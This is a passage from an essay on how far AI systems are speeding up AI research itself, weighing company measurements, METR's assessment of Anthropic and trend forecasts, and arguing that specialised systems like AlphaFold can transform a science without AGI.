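Closeness by effect means how much a system speeds up AGI's arrival. AI researchers spend much of their time writing code, running experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. A language model can help with all of these. If its help leads to a better model that helps even more, progress could accelerate. Researchers call this cycle recursive self-improvement.

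In an October 2026 experiment called RSI Arena, ten AI agents each received a language model that had only learned to predict text, and a budget for experiments. Each agent had to turn its model into a useful assistant, much as OpenAI's researchers had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist on the pace of AI research, reports that all ten succeeded. GPT-6 Astra produced the best assistant, which made up a median of 76% of the difference between the untuned model and the one used as a reference.

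The post also collects the companies' own measurements. Anthropic rated its internal AI research tasks by how much of the work Claude did. Claude led fewer than 1% of them in February 2026 and 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At OpenAI in August, AI agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. That figure includes all running time, whether or not the agents produced anything useful.

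EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement. In one evaluation, the model rewrote the training process for a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 42.87%. This speedup may not carry over to a model that takes months to train.

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The team found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The team was confident that faster growth in computing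 power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI's help alone would make progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as before.

Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

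Anthropic's statements were more cautious. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic did not claim a sustained doubling in either document. These statements conflict with METR's estimate less than they seem to, because METR's 1.9 covers every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's August statement covers only AI's help. The comparable figure is 1.7, which is also below two.

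Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, something other than their own work must be limiting progress, which is only about twice as fast as before. For instance, experiments still need computing time, and more productive researchers may have to wait for it. The employees may also overestimate their gains.

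None of these measurements shows that AGI is getting closer at the same rate. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and memory and continuous learning may improve more slowly. AI may also be worse at choosing research ideas than at carrying them out. The TasteVal benchmark tests how well models judge which experiments are worth running. On one of its measures, performance has recently doubled about every three months, but on a stricter one doubling takes 14.6 months, according to therandomarchivist. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

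Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027 by extending several trends, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of these trends rely on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group's earlier models gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November 2026, which is a good reason for them to expect faster progress but also to be less confident in any new date.

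The evidence that language models speed up AI research is still much stronger than the evidence that AlphaFold does. AlphaFold's predictions once helped to train its replacement, but the benefit was only a better protein model. A specialised system brings AGI closer only if its speciality is useful for building AI, as chip design might be.

A superhuman AI researcher could be a specialist, since it would not need to know any law or medicine. Developers seem likely to build it from a general language model, but the system that does most to speed up the arrival of AGI might be narrower than an ordinary chatbot.

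### Large effects without AGI

"Maybe we don't need AGI right now," Marcus said in a lecture quoted by R&D World. His favourite AI system is AlphaFold 3, which he calls "about as specialized as you can get".

AlphaFold shows that a forecast of AGI can be a poor guide to when AI will change a particular science. A biologist in 2018 could not have used such a forecast to predict when AI would change the study of protein structures, or to prepare for it. The change came two years later, from a system that would score close to zero on most scales of generality.

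An AGI forecast can also lead readers to expect scientific results too early. If AGI arrived in 2028, a drug it designed that year would still need years of trials in patients. Inc. Russia notes that AI cannot shorten many of the experiments that physics, chemistry and biology depend on.

For many purposes it would be more useful to forecast the event that matters, such as the first approval of a drug designed by AI, or the point at which companies no longer need human AI researchers. Even forecasts of AGI's consequences depend on the criterion. Metaculus has a median forecast of 7.4% annual growth in the world economy five years after AGI. On its own median dates, that would be 2032 if AGI means weakly general AI, and 2035 if it means the first general AI system.

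A list of specialised breakthroughs can't replace a date for AGI, because one system that could do most desk jobs would affect many occupations at once. Governments would have to plan for that differently than for a breakthrough in a single science. Hassabis is preparing for both, as he expects AGI by 2029 and also runs Isomorphic Labs. He told Mint that the company aims to build "many models" and a whole new process for discovering drugs.
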